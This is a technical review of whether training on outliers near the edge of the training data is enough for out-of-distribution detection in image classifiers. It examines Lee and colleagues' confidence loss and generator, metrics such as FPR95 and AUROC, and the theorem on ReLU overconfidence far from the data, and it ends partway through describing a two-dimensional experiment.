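# Are out-of-distribution examples near the edge of the training data enough to detect most out-of-distribution inputs?

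## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier should reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish. A driving system that encounters an object absent from its training data should warn the driver and hand over control.

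Developers can train an OOD detector on examples of OOD inputs. These examples, real or generated, are called auxiliary outliers, and those that lie just outside the in-distribution data are called boundary outliers. The claim is that training on boundary outliers alone is enough for a detector to catch most OOD inputs. The reasoning is that a detector that rejects inputs just outside the in-distribution data will also reject inputs further out.

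### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector computes a number from each input x, the score S(x), and compares it with a fixed threshold λ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) let high scores mean that an input is familiar, so the detector labels it in-distribution if S(x) ≥ λ and OOD otherwise. The system uses the model's answer if the detector accepts the input, and relies on a fallback, such as a second sensor or a doctor who reads the scan, if the detector rejects it.

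The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability it assigns to any class. A neural classifier with K classes produces K raw numbers, the logits f₁ to f_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so a classifier for cats and dogs has to divide all its probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane, and ordinary training doesn't determine how it does so.

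The division is often very lopsided. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used evolutionary search and gradient methods to produce images that people cannot recognise as anything, and leading networks of the time assigned them to familiar classes with 99.99% confidence. High confidence can also occur without a deliberate search. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on plain Gaussian noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks made of piecewise linear units, a large family, become arbitrarily confident as one scales almost any input up without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so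 the theorem does not apply directly to images.

Confidence can still be of use as a score, because a detector needs only the ranking to be right. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than in-distribution ones, even where both get a lot of it. The measures that researchers use for detectors are accordingly measures of ranking. Take a classifier for cats and dogs, with the top probability as its score, and ten pictures with these hypothetical scores:

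| Picture | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, facing the camera | in-distribution | 0.99 |
| Dog, facing the camera | in-distribution | 0.97 |
| Cat on a sofa | in-distribution | 0.94 |
| Dog running | in-distribution | 0.90 |
| Dog half under a blanket | in-distribution | 0.62 |
| Airplane | OOD | 0.96 |
| Wolf | OOD | 0.71 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.55 |
| Page of print | OOD | 0.53 |
| Television static | OOD | 0.51 |

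FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Accepting four of the five in-distribution pictures would be only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.62 to accept all five. At that threshold the detector also accepts the airplane and the wolf, which are two of the five OOD pictures, so FPR95 is 40%. "FPR" stands for false positive rate. The "positive" class is the in-distribution one, so a false positive is a missed OOD input. Readers used to alarms may expect it to be an in-distribution input wrongly flagged as OOD.

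AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score, here a lower one, than a random in-distribution input. Five OOD pictures and five in-distribution pictures make 25 pairs. The teapot, the page and the static each score below all five cats and dogs, so 15 pairs are correctly ordered. The wolf scores below four of the cats and dogs and the airplane below two, which brings the total to 21 of 25, an AUROC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

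The two measures can change by quite different amounts. If the dog under the blanket had scored 0.80, the threshold would rise to 0.80 and exclude the wolf. FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only slightly, to 88%. This is because FPR95 depends heavily on the few hardest in-distribution inputs, whereas AUROC averages over all inputs. Both also depend on which OOD inputs the tester includes, and therefore on how closely those inputs resemble the mix the detector receives in use.

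Some papers report 100 minus FPR95 as the true negative rate. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017), where the claim about boundary outliers originated, reports a true negative rate of 14.0% for an ordinary classifier trained on small photographs of objects and tested on pictures of scenes. This is equivalent to an FPR95 of 86.0%.

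Ordinary classifiers have improved greatly since 2017, but their confidence is still a weak detector of OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with four scores computed from the logits. The average FPR95 was above 60%. On OOD close-ups of striped surfaces, the scores did about as well as chance. They attribute this weakness to the scores measuring doubt about which known class to assign, rather than doubt about whether any known class applies.

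The airplane in the table shows that a threshold that rejects a boundary outlier can still accept a more distant input. Suppose an engineer raises the threshold to 0.75 to reject the wolf. The new threshold also wrongly rejects the dog under the blanket, but it still accepts the airplane, which most people would consider much less similar to cats and dogs than the wolf is.

### Why nobody can simply collect the examples

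If confidence is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to show the detector examples of OOD inputs, but they can't all be listed. Any point outside the training distribution can count as OOD, so the set of possible OOD inputs is infinite, as Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

The number of possible digital images is finite, but far too large to train on them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, which makes about 10 to the power of 7,398 different pictures. CIFAR-10, a widely used set of pictures of that size, has 50,000 for training. Drawing auxiliary outliers at random from the whole space would not help much either, because almost every draw would be coloured static, and a detector could learn to reject static without learning anything about wolves or teapots.

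The other option is to guess which OOD inputs will turn up and collect those. Lee and colleagues call this often infeasible and fragile, since it requires advance knowledge of inputs that are supposed to be unforeseen. Boundary outliers look attractive by comparison because a developer could in principle make them from the in-distribution data alone. Any OOD input that arrived later would have to lie beyond them.

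### What "just outside" can mean

"Just outside" presupposes a distance, and researchers use at least three.

Distance from the training data can be measured in input space. For images, this means comparing pixel values, and a new picture's distance from the data is the smallest difference between it and any training picture. This measure requires no model and is easy to compute, but it matches poorly with how similar pictures look to people. For example, moving a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the left changes most of its pixel values but barely changes how it looks.

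A second measure is distance in a network's learned features. A classifier reduces each picture to a list of numbers, called features, which its final layer uses to choose a class. Two pictures are close if their features are similar. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the mean features of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely the training data's features spread in each direction. This distance depends on the network, so two pictures that are close in one network may be far apart in another trained to distinguish different classes.

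A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much that matters. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the OOD inputs. Telling cats from trucks does not require knowing what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the network had not learned it. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

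The third sense is similarity of meaning. In this sense, a wolf is closer to a dog than a teapot is, regardless of how similar the images look. Researchers sometimes judge this by eye and sometimes from the class names. In another experiment, Li and colleagues measure it as the cosine similarity between the vectors that the language model BERT assigns to the classes.

A picture can be near the training data in one of these senses and far from it in another. The airplane is far in meaning from the cats and dogs the classifier was trained on, and it is probably far in pixels too, since it is a grey shape against a bright sky. But its features may be close to those of the cats if it contains whatever the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Li and colleagues give this as a case where a classifier can be confidently wrong. A boundary outlier chosen for its pixels or its meaning could be far from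 that airplane in the feature space the detector uses.

An input can also lie some way from the training data in pixel values but show the same content. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model that is trained on daytime pictures and then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness are quite different. This is usually called covariate shift, a change in the input's appearance but not its class. A semantic shift is a change in what the input is about, typically the arrival of a new class.

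Mukhoti and colleagues combine appearance and meaning into a division that keeps the two apart:

| | Similar in meaning to the training data | Different in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks similar** | in-distribution | near OOD |
| **Looks different** | shifted | far OOD |

For the cat-and-dog classifier, the wolf is near OOD, a cat photographed at night is shifted, and the page of print is far OOD. To make the table's categories measurable, Mukhoti and colleagues compute visual similarity with a metric that compares the activations of a pre-trained network and agrees well with human judgement. They measure similarity of meaning by how much several trained classifiers disagree, because they expect pictures of unfamiliar classes to make such classifiers disagree. Both measures rely on trained networks, so they do not fully provide the model-independent measure of nearness that Mukhoti and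 colleagues say the field lacks.

Other papers define near and far OOD differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark collection, defines near OOD as a semantic shift alone and far OOD as a semantic shift plus an obvious change of appearance. By this definition, small grey pictures of clothing are near OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits because the two sets share a plain background style, even though clothing and digits are not close in meaning. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) separates near from far OOD by meaning, and uses "near shift" and "far shift" for changes in the statistics of the input. Usage has changed even when the training data is ImageNet. *OpenOOD* listed the nature photographs of iNaturalist separately from its far group, while Krumpl and colleagues count them as far OOD.

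These distinctions affect test results. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network and sorted the test inputs into near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. The group an input belonged to accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor, and the near group was the hardest. So a result for "OOD inputs" in general can change considerably with the choice of test sets. Difficulty is also an unreliable measure of distance. With their digit classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 96% on handwritten characters from other alphabets but only 90% on Gaussian noise, although the characters look more like digits than the noise does.

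Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should reject shifted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as in-distribution, since a good classifier should recognise a cat in poor light. Yang and colleagues call this the mainstream view in their survey, but allow that in a high-risk field such as medical imaging, a system may do better to refuse any image that departs from its training conditions. The broad definition of OOD given at the start includes shifted inputs, so a test that leaves them out tests a narrower claim.

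### The claim as an argument

The claim that boundary outliers are enough is the conclusion of an argument with four premises.

1. **Boundary outliers can be obtained.** Developers can collect or generate examples that really are outside the in-distribution data, and only just outside.
2. **They surround the data.** The examples cover the edge in every direction from which OOD inputs may come. The short name for this is coverage.
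3. **Rejection propagates outward.** A detector that has learned to reject the boundary outliers also rejects whatever lies beyond them.
4. **The inputs met in use lie beyond them.** OOD inputs do not fall into the gap between the data and the boundary outliers.

If all four conditions hold, the detector rejects the OOD inputs it receives. Some of these conditions are fairly explicit in the literature. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) states that propagation is an assumption, and that the generated examples have to cover the edge as well as lie close to it. It also suggests that coverage takes more than a ring of examples around a cloud of points. Natural images occupy a thin surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel values, so an outlier can lie either off the surface or on it, beyond the last of the training examples. The paper's method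 generates both kinds.

The first premise is still hard to meet. *BOOD* (2025) makes outlier images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It starts from features near the classifier's decision boundaries and pushes them across. *BOOD* lists as a limitation that the classifier used to check the crossing can be mistaken, which results in poor-quality outliers. The outliers may also miss parts of the data's outer edge, because a decision boundary separates one known class from another and need not run along that edge.

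Each premise can fail while the other three hold. In a two-dimensional illustration, the in-distribution data fill a disc of radius 1, and the boundary outliers lie in a ring at radius 1.1.

If the generator also places some of its "outliers" inside the disc, the first premise fails. The detector then learns to give low scores to ordinary inputs, so accepting 95% of them requires a lower threshold, which lets OOD inputs in. If the ring covers only the right half of the circle, the coverage premise fails, and an input far out on the left may be accepted even if rejection spreads well on the right.

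Propagation fails if the ring is complete but the detector learns to reject only a band, say from radius 1.1 to 3, and accepts inputs beyond it. Training on the ring alone does not rule this out, because the training loss does not depend on what the detector does at radius 10. Lastly, the detector may reject everything from the ring outwards, but the inputs may lie at radius 1.05, in the gap between the training data and the ring. The detector has had no examples to reject there, so it can place its boundary anywhere in that gap.

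A disc drawn on paper has only one kind of distance, but the inputs in the premises have at least three. The argument works only if "surround", "outward" and "beyond" all refer to the same one. If the outliers surround the data in a network's feature space but the test inputs are far from the data in meaning, the second and fourth premises are not satisfied together, because the airplane that is far away in meaning may be inside the ring of outliers in feature space. An experiment that measures nearness by class names may therefore not show what happens in the space where the detector computes its score.

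The claim can still be true if a premise fails. It is about most OOD inputs, so it can hold despite a gap in the ring if few inputs come through the gap. A detector might also reject distant inputs for reasons unrelated to the ring. But without the premise, we lose the reason to expect the detector to work on untested inputs.

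## The original argument that rejection spreads outward from the edge

The premise that rejection spreads outward from the edge comes from Lee and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in 2017 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018. They also built a generator meant to produce outliers at the edge. Training on artificial examples close to the data was already an old idea, but its earlier users only needed a boundary, which a learning program cannot draw without examples on both sides.

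### Near misses in intrusion detection

In *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2001) tried to detect kinds of network attack that were absent from the training data. They had plenty of records of normal connections, but a standard learning program only separates the classes it has examples of, so it has nothing to separate when given only one.

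They therefore added artificial records that were close to the known data but absent from it. They labelled these records "anomaly" and called them near misses. Since they did not know where the true boundary lay, they assumed that it might be very close to the data. They made each near miss by randomly changing the value of one feature in a real record. Their algorithm produces more near misses where a feature value is rare. Fan and colleagues compare sparse regions of the data to small islands in an ocean, which a learning program tends to merge with the large islands unless anomalies lie between them.

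The test data came from a simulated military network and contained 22 types of attack. A rule-learning program trained only on normal connections and near misses flagged 94.26% of the attack connections, and 2.02% of its alarms were for normal connections. The program caught 94.31% of denial-of-service connections but only 1.34% of probes, which scan a network for weaknesses. The overall rate almost entirely reflects denial-of-service connections because they far outnumbered the other attacks.

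Other researchers generated outliers without keeping them near the edge. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, drew theirs uniformly from a sphere and used them to set the free parameters of a classifier trained on one class. *Efficient Generation of Hidden Outliers for Improved Outlier Detection* (2024) cites a 2008 paper by Hempstalk, Frank and Witten as evidence that the classification boundary gets worse if artificial outliers lie too far from the data.

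With a rule learner, rejection extends outward to some degree because of the form of the rules. If it learns that more than 100 failed logins means an anomaly, it also flags 10,000. A neural network's decision regions may not have such a simple shape, so Lee and colleagues needed another reason to expect rejection to extend outward.

### The confidence loss

Their starting point is a change to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They call the new version the confidence loss:

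L(θ) = E_in[−log P_θ(y | x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | x))]

Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable weights, and P_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to class y for input x.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, averaged over in-distribution examples with their correct labels. It falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct class.

The second term is an average over auxiliary outliers. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it equals the average over the K classes of log((1/K) / P_k), where P_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k. It is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability and grows as the probabilities become more unequal. For the cat-and-dog classifier, an outlier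 with probabilities of 99% and 1% adds about 1.61, while one with 60% and 40% adds about 0.02. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Later researchers call this kind of training outlier exposure, after the paper *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*.

The extra term did not noticeably interfere with ordinary classification, even though the same network now performs two tasks. With real images as outliers, accuracy rose from 80.14% to 80.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.82% to 94.23% on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house-number digits.

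As with the disc and the ring, the loss does not constrain what the classifier does far from the training examples, so the choice of outliers matters a lot.

### The two-dimensional experiment

Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional problem to show which outliers work best. The in-distribution data were two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The whole space was a square running from −50 to 50 in both directions. The classifier was a network with two hidden layers of 500 units each.

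They trained it twice with the confidence loss, using 100 outliers each time. In the first run they drew the outliers from the entire box, and the classifier still made overconfident predictions near the data. In the second run they drew them from the smaller box [-20,20]², closer to the data, and the classifier was confident only where the labelled data lay. It had zero confidence in the rest of the large box.

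The second result is the evidence for propagation. The small box covers 16% of the large one, and the classifier rejected points in the other 84% even though that region contained no training outliers. Lee and colleagues explain this with the intuition that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space", but they offer no proof. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) object to the idea in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* and identify it as a key assumption of the method.

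The experiment also changed the density of the outliers along with their distance from the data. Both runs used 100 outliers, so there was one per 100 square units in the large box and one per 16 in the small box. The first classifier may have been overconfident near the data simply because few outliers landed there. Lee and colleagues don't report a run with 625 outliers spread over the large box, which would have matched the density of the second run and shown how much each change contributed.

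The outliers in the second run came from a box that extended some way out in every direction, not from a thin ring around the data. The furthest points in the picture were only two and a half times as far from the centre as the box's corners, so "the entire out-of-distribution space" covered a fairly small area. Hein and colleagues' later theorem about growing confidence concerns inputs much further away than any of these points. Also, 100 random points can easily surround two clusters in a plane, but they can't easily surround clusters of images with thousands of pixel values.

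Lee and colleagues found further support when they trained a small network on SVHN images with different sets of outliers in the confidence loss. Photographs of objects or scenes improved detection more than synthetic noise did, which they took as a sign that outliers closer to the data are more effective. That is a reasonable reading, but photographs also differ from noise in other ways, such as being far more varied, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of closeness.

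### A generator of boundary outliers

In a plane, one can choose a smaller box. For images, Lee and colleagues modified a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture came from the training data rather than from G. In an ordinary GAN, G learns to make pictures that D cannot distinguish from real ones, so its output comes to resemble the in-distribution data.

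A generator of boundary outliers has to stop short of that. Lee and colleagues give theirs a loss with three parts.

The KL term from the confidence loss, now applied to the generated pictures, pushes samples out of dense regions. G lowers this term by producing pictures for which the classifier gives nearly equal probabilities. This relies on the assumption that the classifier's confidence is high where training examples are common and low where they are rare. The density at x is approximated as roughly exp(KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | x))), so a picture with cat-and-dog probabilities of 99% and 1% has about five times the estimated density of one with equal probabilities.

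The ordinary GAN loss counteracts this by keeping samples close to the data. Pictures that D easily recognises as generated raise the loss, so G can't lower it just by producing static. Lee and colleagues note that without this loss, G might produce pure noise, which is of little use for training.

The last part discourages G from producing the same few pictures. In principle this means maximising the entropy of its output, a measure of how spread out that output is. A GAN gives no formula for the probability of its pictures, so Lee and colleagues instead minimise a "pull-away term", the average squared cosine similarity between the pictures in a batch, which makes the pictures less alike. They found its benefit small and inconsistent, so they left it optional.

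They then train all three networks together, repeating these steps:

1. **Update the discriminator.** Take a batch of training pictures and a batch of generated ones, and adjust D to give a higher probability of being real to the former and a lower one to the latter.
2. **Update the generator.** Adjust G so that D gives its pictures a higher probability of being real and the classifier gives them more nearly equal class probabilities. If the pull-away term is in use, also make them less similar to one another.
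3. **Update the classifier.** With fresh batches, adjust the classifier to label the training pictures correctly and to give equal probabilities on the generated ones.

Lee and colleagues say that this procedure must converge because the objective falls at every step. The argument doesn't work, since step 1 is designed to raise the objective.

A more serious problem is that the classifier and the generator both reduce the KL term. The classifier does so by becoming less confident on the generated images, and the generator by producing images on which the classifier already has low confidence. Nothing in the loss directs the generator to regions where the classifier is wrongly confident, which is where an outlier would be most useful. The generator may still reach some of these regions because the GAN loss draws it towards the data.

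The density map is also partly circular. A classifier's confidence tracks density only if the classifier is unsure away from the data, and ordinary classifiers often aren't. The method is supposed to make the classifier unsure there, but the generator relies on that uncertainty from the start. The generated pictures may also cluster between known classes and miss parts of the outer edge, as *BOOD*'s outliers may.

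Lee and colleagues tested the generator on another two-dimensional problem with two Gaussian clusters. An ordinary GAN's samples covered the dense middle of the data, while theirs lay around the boundary. But the classifier that guided their generator had already learned from outliers in the box [-10,10]², so it had information about where the edge was. With handwritten digits, they used a classifier trained with Gaussian noise as outliers. The generated images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's did, but some were still new digit-like images, and the first premise fails where those are legible digits.

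### What happened with real images

The main experiments used a 13-layer VGGNet, an image classifier, and scored each image by its largest class probability. Apart from SVHN and CIFAR-10, the test sets were TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes), LSUN (scenes in 10 classes) and Gaussian noise. The table shows the percentage of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The "real outliers" were CIFAR-10 for the SVHN classifier and SVHN for the CIFAR-10 classifier. The last two columns show training with the generator, first without and then with the pull-away term.

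| In-distribution | OOD test images | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated | Generated, pull-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (seen in training) | 90.1 | 92.3 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | Noise | 56.1 | 100.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (seen in training) | 25.4 | 13.2 |
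| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 10.1 | 35.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.8 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 2.8 | 3.5 | – | – |

The SVHN classifier trained with CIFAR-10 outliers almost perfectly rejected two other sets of photographs and noise, none of which were in its training data. This is the best evidence in the paper that rejection can extend beyond the outliers used in training. But it isn't evidence about boundary outliers in particular, because pictures of cats and trucks are not near the edge of a dataset of house numbers.

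The same method failed when Lee and colleagues swapped the two datasets. The VGGNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 learned to reject 99.8% of SVHN images, but it rejected only 10.8% of LSUN scenes, down from 14.0% when it was trained without outliers. A detector that rejected images at random, while accepting 95% of in-distribution ones, would have caught 5%. The AUROC for LSUN fell from 40.7% to 34.8%. Both values are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the classifier tended to assign higher confidence to LSUN scenes than to CIFAR-10 images. With AlexNet, an older architecture, the share of LSUN scenes rejected also fell, from 10.7% to 8.1%.

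Lee and colleagues attribute this failure to SVHN not effectively covering the other OOD images. SVHN's house numbers look rather alike, so they probably cover only a small part of the edge of a varied dataset like CIFAR-10. A classifier can learn to recognise them without learning much about other unfamiliar images.

The form of the training also made some difference. Lee and colleagues compared the confidence loss with a reject class, an extra output class trained to receive the outliers. Their appendix describes the in-distribution data as SVHN, but the outliers and accuracies it lists are those of the CIFAR-10 classifier. With the reject class, the classifier caught 99.6% of SVHN images but 0.0% of TinyImageNet, LSUN and noise images. The AUROC for noise was 0.1%, meaning that the detector rated almost every noise image as more likely to be in-distribution than almost every CIFAR-10 image.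 With the confidence loss, the classifier caught 10.5% of LSUN images in this comparison. Lee and colleagues attribute the reject class's result to overfitting to the outliers seen in training.

Only the experiments with generated outliers test the claim about boundary outliers. The results support it when SVHN is the in-distribution data. The detector rejected at least 90% of every OOD set listed, without training on any real OOD images. With CIFAR-10, the share of LSUN scenes rejected rose from 14.0% to 39.1%, which is also the figure in slides from the Algorithmic Intelligence Lab (2018), the research group behind the paper. The paper's introduction gives 49.1%, which includes the pull-away term, but even at that rate the detector missed more than half of the scenes.

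The improvement was also uneven. Adding the pull-away term helped with LSUN and TinyImageNet but reduced the share of SVHN images rejected from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly less than the share rejected by the classifier trained without outliers. The AUROC for SVHN still rose from 46.6% without outliers to 69.5%, so the scores separated SVHN from in-distribution images better overall, even though the detector rejected no more SVHN images at the chosen threshold.

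We can't tell from these numbers which premise failed for CIFAR-10. The generator may have left gaps around the data or produced pictures that were not really outliers, or the classifier may have learned to reject the generated pictures but not inputs farther from the data. Lee and colleagues compared their generator with an ordinary GAN trained to imitate the in-distribution data. Using the ordinary GAN's pictures as outliers often helped, but their modified generator did better in every case. They suggest that an ordinary GAN imitates its data imperfectly and so produces a few boundary samples by accident. That fits the idea that samples near the edge are useful, but it doesn't show that they are enough.

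Lee and colleagues' choice of settings probably made their results look better than they would be on unforeseen inputs. They used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune β, the batch size and the learning rate, and reported the best test result for each method, even though they present sampling near the data as a way to avoid any assumption about the OOD inputs seen at test time. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, by contrast, describes its auxiliary data as entirely disjoint from the test data. Lee and colleagues' classifiers are also weak by current standards, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

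## Whether rejection at the edge extends to distant inputs

The premise that rejection propagates outward can fail even in one dimension. Suppose the in-distribution data fill the interval from −1 to 1, and a detector trains on them together with a single boundary outlier at 1.5. In this example a high output marks an input as anomalous. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the basic unit of many neural networks. Two possible detectors are:

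A(x) = relu(x − 1.25)

B(x) = relu(x − 1.25) − 2·relu(x − 1.75)

| Input x | Role in training | A(x) | B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | in-distribution | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | boundary outlier | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | none | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| 10 | none | 8.75 | −7.75 |

The two functions agree on all of the training data, so any loss computed from their outputs there is the same for both. With a threshold of 0.125, A rejects everything above 1.375. B rejects only a band from 1.375 to 2.125, and accepts the input at 10. (Both accept the input at −10, but that is a failure of coverage, since there was no outlier on the left.)

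A second outlier at x = 3 would rule out B but not relu(x − 1.25) − 2·relu(x − 4), which equals A up to x = 4 and then falls to −3.25 at x = 10. Wherever the farthest outlier is, some function matches A up to that point and turns down just beyond it.

The choice between A and B therefore depends on the model and how it is trained. A network with only one hidden unit can represent A but not B. A penalty on large weights would also favour A, since B needs the same unit plus a second one with a larger output weight. Rejection at the edge may well extend to distant inputs for reasons like these, but results from one type of model may not apply to another.

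### What an ideal detector would learn

More in-distribution data and better training would not remove the ambiguity. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what several kinds of detector would learn under ideal conditions. The simplest kind separates in-distribution examples from auxiliary outliers. If it sees equal numbers of both, its ideal output is the probability that x is in-distribution:

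r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_aux(x))

Here p_in is the density of the in-distribution data at x, and p_aux is the density of the auxiliary outliers. Where both densities are zero, as at the input 10 in the example above, the formula gives 0/0, so the detector has no correct value to learn. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. A thin ring of boundary outliers does not cover it.

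Switching to another training loss leaves the gap in place. With a reject class, the ideal classifier gives that class a probability of 1 − r(x). With the confidence loss, and equal weight on the two kinds of example, the ideal probability of class y among K classes is

P(y | x) = r(x)·p_in(y | x) + (1 − r(x))/K

where p_in(y | x) is the probability of class y for an in-distribution input. Both depend on r(x), so both are undefined in the same places.

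Many distributions have no sharp edge, and for these the ideal detector can misclassify distant inputs with high confidence. Suppose the in-distribution data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The two densities are equal at 1.89 and 6.11. The ideal detector classifies inputs between these points as outliers and inputs above 6.11 as in-distribution. At 10, both densities are tiny, but the outliers' density is so much smaller that the detector assigns a probability close to 1 to the input being in-distribution.

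Widening the outliers' distribution fixes this. With a standard deviation of 2 and the same mean, the ideal detector rejects everything above 1.42 and everything below −3.42, even though very few outliers lie that far to the left. In this example, whether rejection extends to distant inputs depends on how broadly the outliers are spread, and packing them tightly around the edge works worse.

If the outliers are spread everywhere as uniform noise, r(x) is defined for every image, but Bitterwolf and colleagues show that it then ranks images exactly as p_in(x) would. They doubt that a detector can learn much about photographs of unfamiliar classes by telling familiar photographs from noise. They also note that their results describe a limit which real training may approach extremely slowly, and that networks have inductive biases, which determine their outputs where the training data do not.

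### Why ReLU classifiers become confident far from the data

For classifiers built from relu units, the tendency is towards high confidence. The proof by Hein and colleagues, whose theorem came up earlier, follows one input x as a factor α scales it up:

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant.
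2. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The path αx is a straight line, so it cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k is a slope that depends on the direction of x, and a_k is a constant. The class with the largest slope gets further ahead of the others as α grows.
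4. The softmax function depends on the gaps between logits. As the gaps grow without limit, the probability of the leading class approaches one.

For two classes with slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constants, the gap is 0.2α. The confidence is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50.

The argument fails only if two or more classes tie for the largest slope. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have the same linear function in any region, so ties occur only in a negligible set of directions. They consider this assumption very weak because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it.

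The theorem holds for almost any weights, including those learned by training on boundary outliers. Even outliers that completely surrounded the training data in input space would therefore not keep such a classifier's confidence low arbitrarily far from the data. A detector that uses this confidence as its score accepts almost any input that is scaled up far enough.

The theorem does not apply to some architectures. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Confidence then cannot come arbitrarily close to one, but it can still be high, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 99.995%. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it uses a scale fixed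 from the training data, which a distant input can exceed.

### The confidence loss and the reject class

In 2019, Vernekar and colleagues applied the theorem to the method of Lee and colleagues. The confidence loss makes the logits nearly equal at the boundary outliers. To keep confidence low at any distance, the classifier would also need a tie for the largest slope in every region that extends to infinity. The loss doesn't enforce those ties, because two logits can be equal at an outlier and separate beyond it.

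They recommend a reject class instead. In each of the infinite regions, some class's probability will still approach one, but the detector works if that class is the reject class. This requires the reject class to have the largest slope, which is much easier to satisfy than an exact tie because a small change in the weights would usually not change the order of the slopes. There is also some reason to expect this when the outliers surround the data, because the reject logit has to be lower than the other logits on the data and higher at the outliers, so it rises relative to them from the data to the outliers. If it keeps rising relative to them farther out, the detector rejects distant inputs too.

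That expectation can fail, as Detector B in the opening example shows. Its output rises across the edge and then falls. Vernekar and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the desired solution, and that it depends on how well the outliers follow the edge.

They tested both methods on two-dimensional data with two in-distribution classes, drawn from Gaussians centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Points more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. They used a ReLU network like that of Lee and colleagues and drew OOD test points uniformly from the same large square.

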